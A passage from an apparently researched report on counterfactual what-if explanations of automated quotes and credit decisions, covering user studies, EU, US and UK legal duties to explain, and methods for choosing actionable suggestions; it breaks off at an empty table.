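Participants preferred the contrastive explanation by 112 choices to 45 in the childcare scenarios and by 117 to 78 in the telecoms ones. For telecoms, they had a clear preference only when the prediction differed from their guess. For childcare, they preferred it either way, but the ratings still depended on surprise:

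| Average rating out of 5 | Prediction matched the guess: contrastive / basic | Prediction did not match: contrastive / basic |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare: helps me understand the AI's reasoning | 3.61 / 3.20 | 3.61 / 2.66 |
| Childcare: makes me willing to act on the prediction | 3.64 / 3.41 | 3.40 / 2.87 |
| Telecoms: is complete | 3.18 / 2.99 | 3.35 / 2.72 |
| Telecoms: makes me willing to act on the prediction | 3.14 / 3.17 | 3.25 / 2.83 |

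In the childcare scenarios, the contrastive explanation's lead over the basic one grew when the prediction surprised people, because they thought less of the basic explanation, not more of the contrastive one. When the prediction matched their guess, they found more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material in the longer, contrastive explanation than in the basic one. This difference disappeared when they were surprised. An explanation that addresses an expectation seems to be a mild nuisance to people who didn't have that expectation.

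The contrastive explanations contained the basic one and were twice as long, so some of the preference may have been for more information. That can't account for all of it, because people chose one type of contrastive explanation no more often than the basic one (22 times against 26). This type explained why a particular input had made no difference even though the outcome was as expected.

Riveiro and Thill looked for a similar effect in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021) and didn't find it. They showed 181 people the outputs of a program that sorts texts into categories, and explained either why the program had chosen a category (a factual explanation) or why it had chosen that category instead of another (which the researchers call counterfactual). They predicted that factual explanations would suit outputs people had expected and that counterfactual ones would suit unexpected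 outputs. Factual explanations did suit expected outputs, but neither kind seemed appropriate for unexpected ones, although there were signs that the counterfactual explanations contained some of what people needed.

In a follow-up study, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people which explanation they would like. When the system's output matched their expectations, most wanted no explanation, and the others wanted a factual one. When it didn't match, people who answered a multiple-choice question disagreed, while those who answered in their own words slightly favoured an explanation of how the system works internally.

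The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies asked different questions. Maruf and colleagues asked which of two explanations was better, when one was the same as the other but with something added. Riveiro and Thill asked whether an explanation was suitable at all. An explanation can be better than the alternative and still be unsuitable. The contrastive explanations' ratings of 3.2 to 3.6 out of 5 suggest that people found them acceptable but not great.

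A bigger difference between the studies may be whether the participant or the system was wrong. In the childcare task, participants guessed from a few facts about a family, so a surprising prediction could easily mean that they had missed something. In the 2021 study, participants could read the text and see what it was about. Riveiro (2024), in *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, describes that study's hypotheses in terms of correct and incorrect predictions, so the surprising outputs were mistakes. Someone who sees a football report filed under "medicine" knows it is wrong, and a description of what would have put it under "sport" doesn't make it right. They might well want to know how the program works and whether to keep using it. This is an interpretation, since nobody has run both designs with the same task, but it fits the wish for explanations of the system's inner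 workings. Riveiro has also speculated that people first want to learn how a system works and can use counterfactuals once they know the basics.

In interviews by Jin and colleagues, most participants wanted to know why when the AI contradicted their own view, either to find its mistake or to see whether it had noticed something they hadn't. Some who were confident in their own judgement lost trust in the AI and did not investigate further. Others wanted to check whether the AI had all the information they had, and to correct or add to what it had. After a surprising quote, a list of the data behind the price with an "edit" button may therefore be more useful than any explanation.

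### Surprise without disappointment

Most surprises in these studies were neither good nor bad for the participant. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, separated surprise from disappointment by including a pleasant surprise. They built a fake dating site and recruited 227 single people in the United States. After a questionnaire, participants read that the site normally gave each user five "Top Picks". They then saw five, two or ten, with a note on whether this was the usual number. They also got a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a concise one or none, which made nine groups of about 25 people.

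Detailed explanations increased trust and people's sense of understanding when the site delivered more or fewer matches than promised. When it delivered the promised number, concise explanations worked better. *To explain or not?*, a Penn State news article about the study, also reports that people who got too few matches (two) needed a detailed explanation. But according to the article, people who got more than promised (ten) needed only a simple one, and people who got the promised five trusted the site without any explanation.

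The researchers expected people with ten matches to be satisfied and ask no questions, but the article reports that these people also wanted to understand the reasoning. Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that extra matches may make users worry that their criteria are not selective enough, so the surprise may not have been entirely pleasant. Even so, the result suggests that people may want an explanation for a price drop as well as for a price rise.

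All this evidence is about transparency in general, because the site explained how its algorithm worked but showed nobody a what-if explanation such as "with a wider age range you would have had five matches". The experiment also measured only whether people felt they understood the algorithm, not whether they did.

### What did the person expect?

Explaining a surprising result requires knowing what the person expected, and people rarely say. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) points out that the expectation is easy to infer when only two results are possible, because a refused applicant must have hoped for an approval. With three or more, the system has to choose which alternative to address. It can ask the person or try to predict the expectation from information about them.

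A price has any number of alternatives, but an insurer can make a good guess at the one a driver expected. A driver who paid 780 euros last year probably expected to pay about 780 again. That price is also a less arbitrary target than 750 for the counterfactual search, and the explanation could then be "with 3,000 fewer km a year you would pay 780 euros, the same as last year."

Whether this sentence answers the driver's question depends on why the price rose. If the driver covered 12,000 km the year before and 15,000 km now, the sentence explains the rise and shows how to reverse it. If the insurer raised its base price from 240 to 300 euros, the sentence is still true, but it leaves out the reason for the rise and could look like an attempt to hide it. The explanation should then start with the 60-euro increase in the base price. Leaving out the cause may be part of why counterfactuals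 disappointed people in the text experiment. Unexpected events mostly make people look for causes, while events they could have controlled make them imagine alternatives. A surprise alone is a good reason to give a causal explanation, and a what-if explanation can follow if the person can do something about the outcome.

### High stakes

The evidence is indirect and doesn't clearly show that people want what-if explanations more when more depends on the result. In Ramon and colleagues' loan experiment, these explanations were about as popular for mortgages as for laptop loans, though a fictional person's mortgage may not have felt much more important to participants than a laptop.

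Real losses could even reduce the demand for what-if explanations. According to Byrne, people suppress counterfactual thoughts about large losses more than about small ones, and take comfort in feeling that the outcome was inevitable. But they also miss the chance to learn from what happened. A family that has just lost a house purchase might not want to read immediately that 4,000 euros more in savings would have been enough, but might need that information before applying again.

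High stakes are still a good reason to make an explanation available and to take care that it is correct, since mistakes do more harm, but they are a weaker reason to show a what-if explanation to someone who hasn't asked for it.

### A decision still to be made

Psychological research also supports the idea that people want to know what they could change while they can still change it. In one study Byrne describes, people who believed they would play blackjack again came up with more counterfactual thoughts after a game than people who didn't. In another, tourists who survived the 2004 tsunami in Southeast Asia, who had nothing to improve for next time, thought far more about how things could have been worse than better. *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* reviews the research and reports that imagining a better result motivates people if a similar situation can occur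 again and they believe they can do better, but doesn't help otherwise.

Whether people look back or ahead also affects which changes they think of. After trying to solve puzzles, people who looked back tended to excuse themselves ("things would have been better if I'd had more time"). When they looked ahead, they thought of things under their control ("things will be better next time if I concentrate more"). Psychologists call the second kind of thought prefactual. Many what-if explanations of offers are prefactual, since the driver hasn't yet driven next year's kilometres.

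An insurer could therefore show the what-if sentence on the quote page, while the driver can still choose a mileage band or rent a garage. The day after the driver signs a fixed twelve-month contract, the same sentence would mostly cause regret. It becomes useful again shortly before renewal. These studies are about people's own thoughts in games, puzzles and disasters, so applying them to the timing of explanations is an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one.

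### Why asking people is misleading

A company could try to avoid this guesswork by asking its customers when they want explanations. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, describe two problems with asking. People who are offered a particular explanation tend to say yes because accepting seems to have no downside. Researchers in an earlier study called this the "why-not mentality". Survey respondents don't have to read the extra text or wait for the page to load, so these drawbacks of unnecessary explanations don't affect their answers. Open questions avoid this problem but introduce hypothetical bias, because people have to guess what they might have wanted in a situation they aren't in.

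The format of the question matters too. In Riveiro and Thill's work, multiple-choice and free-text answers differed. In the heart-disease experiment by Maruf and colleagues, participants had to ask three questions and could then ask more, but they asked a fourth in only 5% of cases. Some were surely tired or had what they needed, but the low rate is a reason not to treat the three required questions as evidence that people wanted explanations.

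Researchers can avoid both problems by providing real explanations everywhere and recording which ones people open. Deters and several colleagues tried this in an earlier study. The advantage is that people have to make the effort to read the explanations, but someone has to write one for every part of the software in advance. That is a serious obstacle for a word processor, but much less of one for an insurer with a single quote page.

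### Signs that a system can observe

Deters and colleagues propose watching for signs that someone needs an explanation. To find such signs, they asked 66 people about the last three software systems they had used. Participants described moments when they had needed an explanation, what they did and how they felt. The researchers used the answers to compile a catalogue of 17 behaviours, 8 system events, 6 physical reactions and 8 emotions.

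Interrupted work was the most common kind of behaviour, with 85 mentions. It included going back and forth between pages (44 mentions) and cancelling an action, such as abandoning a purchase. Other signs were repeating the same action, clicking on things that don't respond, and long inactivity. The system events included errors, the first use of a complex function, and unusual results, such as a navigation app suggesting an unfamiliar route. A renewal price well above last year's would also be an unusual result.

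Most of the catalogue is about operating software. Of the 163 needs that participants described, 99 were about how to do something and only 35 were about why the system had behaved as it did. Participants went back and forth in 32 of the 99 cases but in only 4 of the 35. For questions about the system's behaviour, repeating an action and restarting were slightly more common, and Deters and colleagues think that people repeat actions to find the reason by trial and error. Someone who enters three different mileages in an insurance quote form is probably doing this. They are already asking a what-if question, which the insurer could answer directly.

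These signs are self-reported, and the researchers haven't yet tested how well they identify people who need an explanation. Participants described what they did when they needed one, so we don't know how often people do the same things when they don't. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 visitors to a quote page need an explanation and 30 of them go back and forth. If a fifth of the other 900 also go back and forth because they are comparing offers, a page that uses this sign would show an explanation to 210 visitors, of whom only 30 (14%) need one. Even for visitors who need an explanation, a clearer page may help more, as Deters and colleagues point out.

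For quotes, refusals and forecasts, a company can detect most of the triggers from its own records, without interpreting mouse movements:

| Trigger | How a system could detect it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome result | A refusal, a price rise, or a forecast above the customer's budget | Good for people's own counterfactual thoughts; moderate for what-if explanations, from invented cases |
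| Surprising result | A large change from the last price or forecast, or from a figure the customer gave | Moderate for wanting some explanation; mixed on which kind, and little of it about what-if explanations |
| High stakes | A large sum, a long contract, or a result that is hard to reverse | Weak and indirect |
| Decision still to be made | An open quote, an approaching renewal date, or a customer trying different inputs | Good for people's own counterfactual thoughts; mostly an extrapolation for what-if explanations |

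## When the law requires an explanation

The law sometimes requires a company to explain a decision. If software refuses someone a loan, both European and American law entitle that person to some explanation. None of these laws requires a what-if statement, although the European Union's highest court has accepted that one may be sufficient. Companies have no duty to give reasons for most insurance quotes and bill forecasts.

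### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. This applies when software makes the decision alone and the decision has legal effects or affects the person about as much. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The software doesn't have to use AI, so a one-line formula can qualify.

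An insurance quote is harder to classify. Guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 suggest that a price can have a significant effect if it is high enough to shut someone out of a service. Paying 840 euros instead of 780 is unlikely to count as a significant effect. But the same guidelines give an example of good practice in which a car insurer sets premiums by driving behaviour and provides an app that compares fictional drivers, including one who brakes at the last minute.

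For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR entitled people to an explanation of decisions about them or only to general information about the system. The word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals in 2017 partly as a way to meet the GDPR's aims, but no ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) supported them until *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

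The case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment and rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency sent CK a score that suggested very good credit, and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The agency provided nothing more, but the city authority enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had complied, so CK went back to court.

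An expert appointed by that court thought the agency had to give CK much more: her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought it should also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Austrian court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

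The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision works and of its result. The company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a description of every step, because most people couldn't understand either.

In paragraph 62, the CJEU wrote that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This permits a what-if explanation without requiring one, and leaves the decision to the national court. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU wrote that this information "could in particular be appropriate". That sounds more like a recommendation, but the press release is not binding.

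The CJEU described the main purpose of the right as enabling people to give their view of a decision and contest it. For that purpose, what would have happened at a different age or address can matter as much as the effect of higher savings, and the court didn't ask for the nearest change or an actionable one. The judgment also requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. An applicant who is told "With 45,000 euros of income we would have approved you" can't tell from this that the company also looked at their address. It therefore seems safest to list the data used and add what-if statements for the most important items, though a national court might accept less.

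A company can't refuse to give an explanation by pointing to a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. What-if statements reveal less than a formula does, but a driver who learns that 4,500 fewer kilometres would save 90 euros can still work out that the insurer charges 2 cents per kilometre.

This right applies only when software decides alone. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubt its effectiveness for this reason, since a bank might avoid the obligation to explain by having an employee approve each result. In 2023 the CJEU made that harder by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling also helps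 explain why CK could demand an explanation from a credit agency even though the phone operator had turned her down.

### Newer European rules on credit and AI

The EU has since set a lower threshold for requiring explanations in consumer credit. Under *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), consumers can request a clear explanation of their creditworthiness assessment if it "involves" automated processing of personal data. The explanation must include the assessment's logic and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also ask the lender to review the assessment, and they have these rights even if they got the loan.

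A lender that refuses an application has to tell the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it has to say so and mention the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. The message doesn't have to include reasons. The directive also requires lenders to tell consumers when an offer is based on automated processing of their data.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and not all of these are in place. Germany's new credit law applies from 20 November 2026, according to *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, a guide from the German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Spain was late, and Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026) reported in early October that Brussels had given the country two months to adapt its law.

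Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a company or authority bases on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider these harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, points out that credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses. The list also includes the pricing of life and health insurance, but not of car insurance.

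It is hard to tell whether Article 86 already applies. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports. But the general date did not change, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, an overview by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. In the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's official online copy of the amended provision (*Article 86*).

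Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so there may be no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until December 2027. Another amended provision exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A credit model introduced in 2025 could therefore stay outside the Act for years. A cautious company would still prepare now to answer requests for explanations.

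Article 86 may add little for credit, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the credit directive displaces it for credit scoring. Article 86 is more likely to matter for life or health insurance, where an employee may set the price after looking at an AI system's output.

### American notices and what they leave out

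In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to send an adverse action notice. The main rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders have 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and have to give the principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. There is no fixed number of reasons, but *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, says that more than four are unlikely to help.

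The reasons have to be specific. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or a score that was too low, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains. The reasons also have to be the real ones, even when the applicant may not see the connection. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score enough to be a principal reason, the lender has to mention it in the notice. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

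Take an invented lender that approves loans from 200 points upwards. An applicant with 180 points has moved house recently and owes $4,000 on credit cards with a combined limit of $5,000. The commentary allows lenders to find the principal reasons by comparing an applicant's points with the average among people who only just passed:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
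|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 34 | −24 |
| Card debt relative to limit | 30 | 44 | −14 |
| Length of employment | 30 | 38 | −8 |
| Income | 50 | 41 | +9 |
| Payment history | 60 | 45 | +15 |

The notice could read, "We are unable to approve your application. Principal reasons: length of residence; card balances in relation to credit limits; length of employment." Suppose card debt below 30% of the limit earns 50 points instead of 30. A counterfactual for the same refusal would be, "If you had owed less than $1,500 on your cards instead of $4,000, we would have approved your application."

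The applicant can't tell from the notice how much any of the three factors mattered or whether improving one would be enough. For example, raising the points for employment to the average would bring the total to only 188. The counterfactual gives this information for card debt, but it omits length of residence, the factor on which the applicant lost the most points. An applicant who has lived at the same address for ten years would want to know about that factor, because the lender must have the wrong date. Someone who thinks the lender treats recent immigrants unfairly would want to know too.

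Giving only the counterfactual would also break the rules, because a lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender could add the sentence about card debt to the notice, since the regulation lets lenders design their own forms (text from CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US rules and last checked them in August 2026).

Even the list of reasons depends on which lawful comparison the lender chooses. The commentary also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants. If that average were 25 points for residence and 47 for card debt, card debt would come first with a difference of 17 points, followed by residence with 15.

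In a 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders that use AI or complex models not to rely on the reasons in its sample forms if these don't accurately describe why they refused someone. The circular was only guidance, and the agency's priorities have since changed. But even without it, the official commentary requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored.

### British insurers: last year's price, but no reason

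In April 2017 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers' conduct, began requiring them to show last year's premium next to the new one in renewal notices and to remind customers that they can compare other offers. Since January 2022 it has also banned insurers from charging customers who renew home or car insurance more than they would charge an equivalent new customer.

These rules let customers see when their price has risen. Customers are likely to want a reason at that point, but the rules don't require the insurer to give one. Under its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, the regulator expects firms to help customers make informed decisions. A what-if sentence could help firms do that, but the duty is a general standard and doesn't prescribe any type of explanation.

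### Explanations that comply but don't help

Górski argues that many legally required explanations are a "regulatory fiction" because the company formally complies but the customer learns nothing they can act on. Lists of model weights are written for developers, and lay readers may not know what to do with them. General weights can also mislead, since a model may give income half the weight overall even though a poor credit history decided a particular case.

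Górski would replace such explanations with a justification that states the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and explains how they support the decision. Nobody expects a judge to describe the neurons that fired during a trial. But a judge who relies on an expert can't just write that the expert decided, and a bank that relies on a credit agency should meet the same standard.

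There is little evidence for this. In the user studies that Górski describes, lawyers were shown technical explanations and found them unfamiliar. The studies didn't show the explanations to people who had been refused a loan, or test whether a justification works better. The criticism also applies mainly to weights and formulas, which the CJEU has already found insufficient on their own if they are too complex. Górski's examples include advice to cancel credit cards, which an applicant could easily follow.

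The main reply to Górski is that people also need reasons to contest a decision. In another of Górski's examples, a counterfactual shows that a bank would have approved an applicant if they had been 50 or younger. Like the law-school counterfactuals that changed race, it is useless as advice but could be evidence of discrimination. It could therefore help the applicant contest the decision, which the CJEU considers the main purpose of the GDPR right.

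This reply doesn't justify every lawful explanation. "Length of residence" gives an applicant little to contest because it omits the figure the lender used. CK received even less information, just a good score and a remark about equal weighting. The criticism is therefore right about explanations that serve neither purpose, but an explanation can be useful without actionable advice. Where there is room for both, a company can give the main reasons with the data behind them, then one change that would have altered the result.

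### What the rules mean for timing

Some duties arise automatically when something happens, and others only when a person asks:

| When | Where | What the company has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| It collects data for a significant decision that software makes alone | EU | General information about the logic and likely consequences |
| It makes a credit offer based on automated processing | EU | A statement that it did so |
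| It refuses credit | EU | Prompt notice and, if processing was automated, the right to human assessment and how to contest |
| It refuses credit | US | Notice within 30 days, with the principal reasons or how to get them |
| It invites a customer to renew an insurance policy | UK | Last year's price next to the new one |
| Someone asks about a significant decision that software made alone | EU | An explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data |
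| Someone asks about a credit assessment that involved automated processing | EU | An explanation of the assessment and, if requested, a review |
| Someone asks about a decision based on a listed high-risk AI system | EU | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, if no other EU right applies; starting date unclear |

None of these rules determines when a what-if explanation should appear with an ordinary car insurance quote or energy forecast. The insurer can put the sentence about 4,500 kilometres on the quote page, show it only when the customer clicks a button, or leave it out.

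If people have a right to an explanation on request, a company also has to keep the version of the model it used for each decision, together with the person's data as they were on that day, for as long as people can ask. A company that overwrites its model every month can't work out what would have changed a decision it made last spring. CK was still trying to get her explanation more than five years after the 2019 ruling, and she was entitled to one based on the procedure the agency had actually applied.

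## Choosing which changes to suggest

"With 4,500 fewer km a year you would pay 750 euros" is one of many true what-if explanations of the driver's quote. The insurer could also mention gentler braking, parking in a garage or a combination of changes. Mileage is the nearest change by the distance measure of Wachter and colleagues, but that measure doesn't account for how hard it would be for this driver to use the car less. To choose a useful suggestion, the insurer needs some idea of how difficult or expensive each change would be for the driver.

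### From a target to a suggestion

The procedure has six steps:

1. Set the target output, preferably as a limit ("750 euros or less").
2. Mark each input as fixed, indirectly changeable or actionable.
3. Give each actionable input a cost per unit of change.
4. Search for the cheapest change that reaches the target.
5. Run the model on the changed inputs to check the result.
6. Discard changes that cannot happen together, and move on to the next cheapest.

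The driver with the 840-euro quote has to save 90 euros. Suppose this driver can change all three inputs in the tariff, and the insurer scores the burden of each change in points that combine effort, money and inconvenience. The insurer assumes 3 points for each 1,000 km less driven, 2 points for each hard-braking event avoided per 1,000 km, and 20 points for a garage. Only the ratios between these points matter.

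| Change | New premium | Cost with the assumed points | Cost if 1,000 km costs this driver 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 fewer km a year | 750 euros | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 fewer braking events | 750 euros | 12 | 12 |
| A garage | 720 euros | 20 | 20 |

With the assumed points, braking is the better suggestion. For a driver who could easily take the train to work, driving 1,000 km less might count as only 1 point, and then mileage is better by a wide margin. The same true sentence can therefore be the best suggestion for one customer and a poor one for another with an identical quote. Mileage is the better suggestion whenever driving 1,000 km less counts as less than about 2.7 points, so the insurer only needs to know whether the driver's figure is above or below that, not its exact value.

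A mixture of changes can also have the lowest score when one change is limited. Suppose the driver could get down from 8 braking events to 4 but no further. That would save 60 euros for 8 points, and driving 1,500 fewer km would save the other 30 euros for 4.5 points. The total of 12.5 points is lower than the 13.5 points for reducing mileage alone.

Checking the result is useful even with such a simple formula, because someone can introduce a mistake after the search. If they round 4,500 km to 4,000 to make the sentence easier to read, the sentence becomes false, because the premium at 4,000 km is 760 euros.

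The last step catches suggestions that are correct for the model but impossible in practice. The driver brakes hard 120 times a year. If the 4,500 km to be given up are quiet motorway trips with only 15 of those events, the other 105 happen over the remaining 10,500 km. The rate then rises from 8 to 10 per 1,000 km, and the premium is 780 euros instead of 750. The search had held the braking rate at 8 while reducing the distance.

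Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, give a similar example about loans. Advice to change occupation may be useless if it leaves out the steps required or the way income and education may change along the way. They describe methods that search through actions instead of inputs. For the insurer, "take the train to work" would be a single action with one difficulty rating and effects on both mileage and braking.

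### Which inputs a person can change

A date of birth is fixed. The number of years without an accident claim is indirectly changeable, since the driver can't set it directly but can drive carefully and wait. Mileage is actionable for most people. Some inputs can change in only one direction, such as age and, almost always, level of education. As Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues point out, inputs such as occupation and income can change in principle, but not for everyone, so some of these labels depend on the person.

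A model may have hardly any inputs that users can change. For *Explainable Approaches for Forecasting Building Electricity Consumption*, a 2023 paper, researchers interviewed four building energy experts and facility managers about what users would want to know. The experts were interested in what-if scenarios, but mainly about things that users control. Most people can control indoor temperature with a thermostat, yet a review of 110 studies that the paper cites found indoor temperature among the inputs in only one of them, compared with 32 for outdoor temperature. The researchers therefore gave priority to indoor conditions in their own model. A utility that wants to offer useful what-if explanations may have to do the same, because a search can't suggest a thermostat setting if the model has no input for it.

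These marks are meant for giving advice, and they hinder checks of whether a model is fair. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues imagine a loan model for which one counterfactual requires $10,000 more income, while another requires $1,000 more and a different gender. The comparison suggests that the model is biased, but a search that treats gender as fixed would never find the second counterfactual. A company can run one search with the marks for its customers and another without them for its own checks.

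### Finding out what a change costs

Few drivers could say how many points 1,000 km is worth to them. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2024) proposes asking people which of two complete plans would be easier to carry out, then applying the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. A common form of the model uses the same formula as Ramon and colleagues' analysis of preferences, with lower cost in place of higher appeal. If the braking plan costs 12 points and the mileage plan 13.5, the model predicts that people will choose braking 82% of the time. The method estimates the costs that best account for many observed choices. The survey can be short because it doesn't have to include every pair of inputs.

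A general survey, however, shows how hard changes are for the average person. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) points out that two people with identical data may have different preferences. Its method asks each person to compare pairs of plans and chooses later questions based on earlier answers. It tolerates inconsistent answers and allows how hard one change is to depend on another. That could matter for a driver who finds it easy to give up either the commute or weekend trips, but not both.

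*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes a method for choosing questions that are easy to answer and reveal as much as possible about how hard different changes would be for a person. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes an interface in which people choose their favourite from a small set of plans. The system uses each choice to update its estimate of how hard different changes would be for that person, and uses the new estimate to choose the next plans.

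Letting people choose from a ready-made list would be simpler, but according to the 2022 paper, a list made for everyone may not contain a change that is easy for a particular person. This is hardly a problem with only three inputs, because the insurer can ask, "Would you find it easier to drive 4,500 km less or to brake hard 2 times per 1,000 km instead of 8?" and use the answer to choose which change to suggest. Learning how hard each person finds each change is more worthwhile for a credit model with dozens of inputs.

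If users can't be asked how hard each change would be for them, a method can allow for that uncertainty. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) tested such a method with 100 synthetic users from a dataset about income. Annotators saw each user's details and preferences, imagined being that user, and chose between the new method's plan and the strongest competitor's. The majority preferred the new method's plan in 57% of cases and the competitor's in 25%, with no preference in the rest. Because the annotators were following preferences they had been given, this is evidence that the method's plans suit the preferences it assumes. Real people's preferences may be different, and people may also be wrong about what they would find easy.

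### Closeness, sparsity, plausibility and diversity

Most research on counterfactual explanations chooses suggestions by general qualities rather than by how hard each change would be for the particular person. A close suggestion changes the inputs by a small total amount, and a sparse one changes few of them. A plausible suggestion leads to a case that resembles real ones. A diverse set contains suggestions that differ from one another.

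These qualities can conflict. Suggesting six fewer braking events is as sparse as possible because it changes only one input, but it would take the driver from 8 events to 2, when the average customer has 3. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues note that one big change may be harder to achieve than several small ones. Plausibility can also conflict with closeness, for example if a search only accepts cases from the model's training data. The nearest real customer who pays 750 euros or less might drive 9,800 km, brake hard 6 times per 1,000 km, park on the street and pay 706 euros. To match this customer, the driver would have to change two inputs and lower the price more than necessary.

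Kuhl and colleagues tested which of these two kinds of suggestion helps people learn. In their online game, players fed leaves from five plants to a pack of aliens, which grew or shrank depending on the mixture. The game had 12 rounds, and after every two, players saw a choice that would have worked better. One group saw the closest better choice, while the other saw the closest better choice that was also in the training data. The researchers expected the second group to learn more.

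Among the 74 players analysed, those who saw the closest changes did better, and their packs were clearly larger by the last two rounds. Yet the two groups found the suggestions about equally helpful, and the more successful group was no better at judging whether each of the five plants mattered. It got 2.9 right on average, compared with 3.2 in the other group and 2.5 for guessing.

Players knew nothing about what aliens eat, so a combination from the training data can't have seemed more realistic to them than any other. They only saw a suggestion further from their own choice. Drivers do know what is realistic and would notice a suggestion to drive a negative number of kilometres. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to require every suggestion to match a real customer, but it doesn't justify allowing impossible ones. Kuhl and colleagues also warn that the closest change can be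 so small that it exploits a quirk of the model. In a complicated credit model, this might be an income 3 euros higher.

DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, is a well-known method for producing diverse sets. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published it in 2020. It searches for several suggestions at once and scores the set on whether the suggestions reach the target, how close they are to the person's inputs, and how far apart they are from each other. For two suggestions at a distance D from each other, the diversity score is

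1 − 1 / (1 + D)²

The suggestions to cut 4,500 km and to cut 4,800 km are 0.1 units apart by the weighted distance, so the pair scores 0.17. The suggestions to cut 4,500 km and to cut six braking events are 4.5 units apart, and that pair scores 0.97. DiCE would therefore favour the second pair, although the score doesn't show whether this driver could manage either change.

### A user study of better suggestions

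Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022), in *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people notice when a method is designed to suggest realistic changes. They compared the original method of Wachter and colleagues with CARE, a newer method that checks that a change reaches the target, leads to a case similar to real ones, keeps related inputs consistent, and respects the user's limits. In the study, they fixed gender and race and allowed age only to increase.

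About half of the 135 participants read that a model had predicted that a person called Charlie would earn less than $50,000 a year. The others read that a model had predicted Charlie would fail a course. All of them rated CARE's suggestions and then those of the original method. When they finally chose between the two, 113 chose CARE and 22 chose the original method.

This comparison of the two search methods was unfair because everyone saw CARE first, and CARE gave five suggestions while the original method gave one. For the income predictions, the ratings differed significantly only on the two questions about the number and variety of suggestions. For the course, CARE also did better on whether the suggestions were realistic and made sense.

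The suggestions explain much of this difference. The original method often changed only age. For students who had failed, it suggested being younger, which is useless. For income, it suggested being older, which is at least possible and takes no effort. The study is good evidence for marking inputs as fixed or one-way, but it can't show whether CARE's other checks are worthwhile.

### Which qualities go with satisfaction

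In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) reanalysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals that 206 people had given for an earlier paper. After excluding 10 people, they found that the ratings of seven qualities together accounted for about 76% of the variation in overall satisfaction. The last column shows how much higher satisfaction was for each extra point on a quality, with the other ratings held constant.

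| Quality | What people rated | Difference in satisfaction per point |
|---|---|---|
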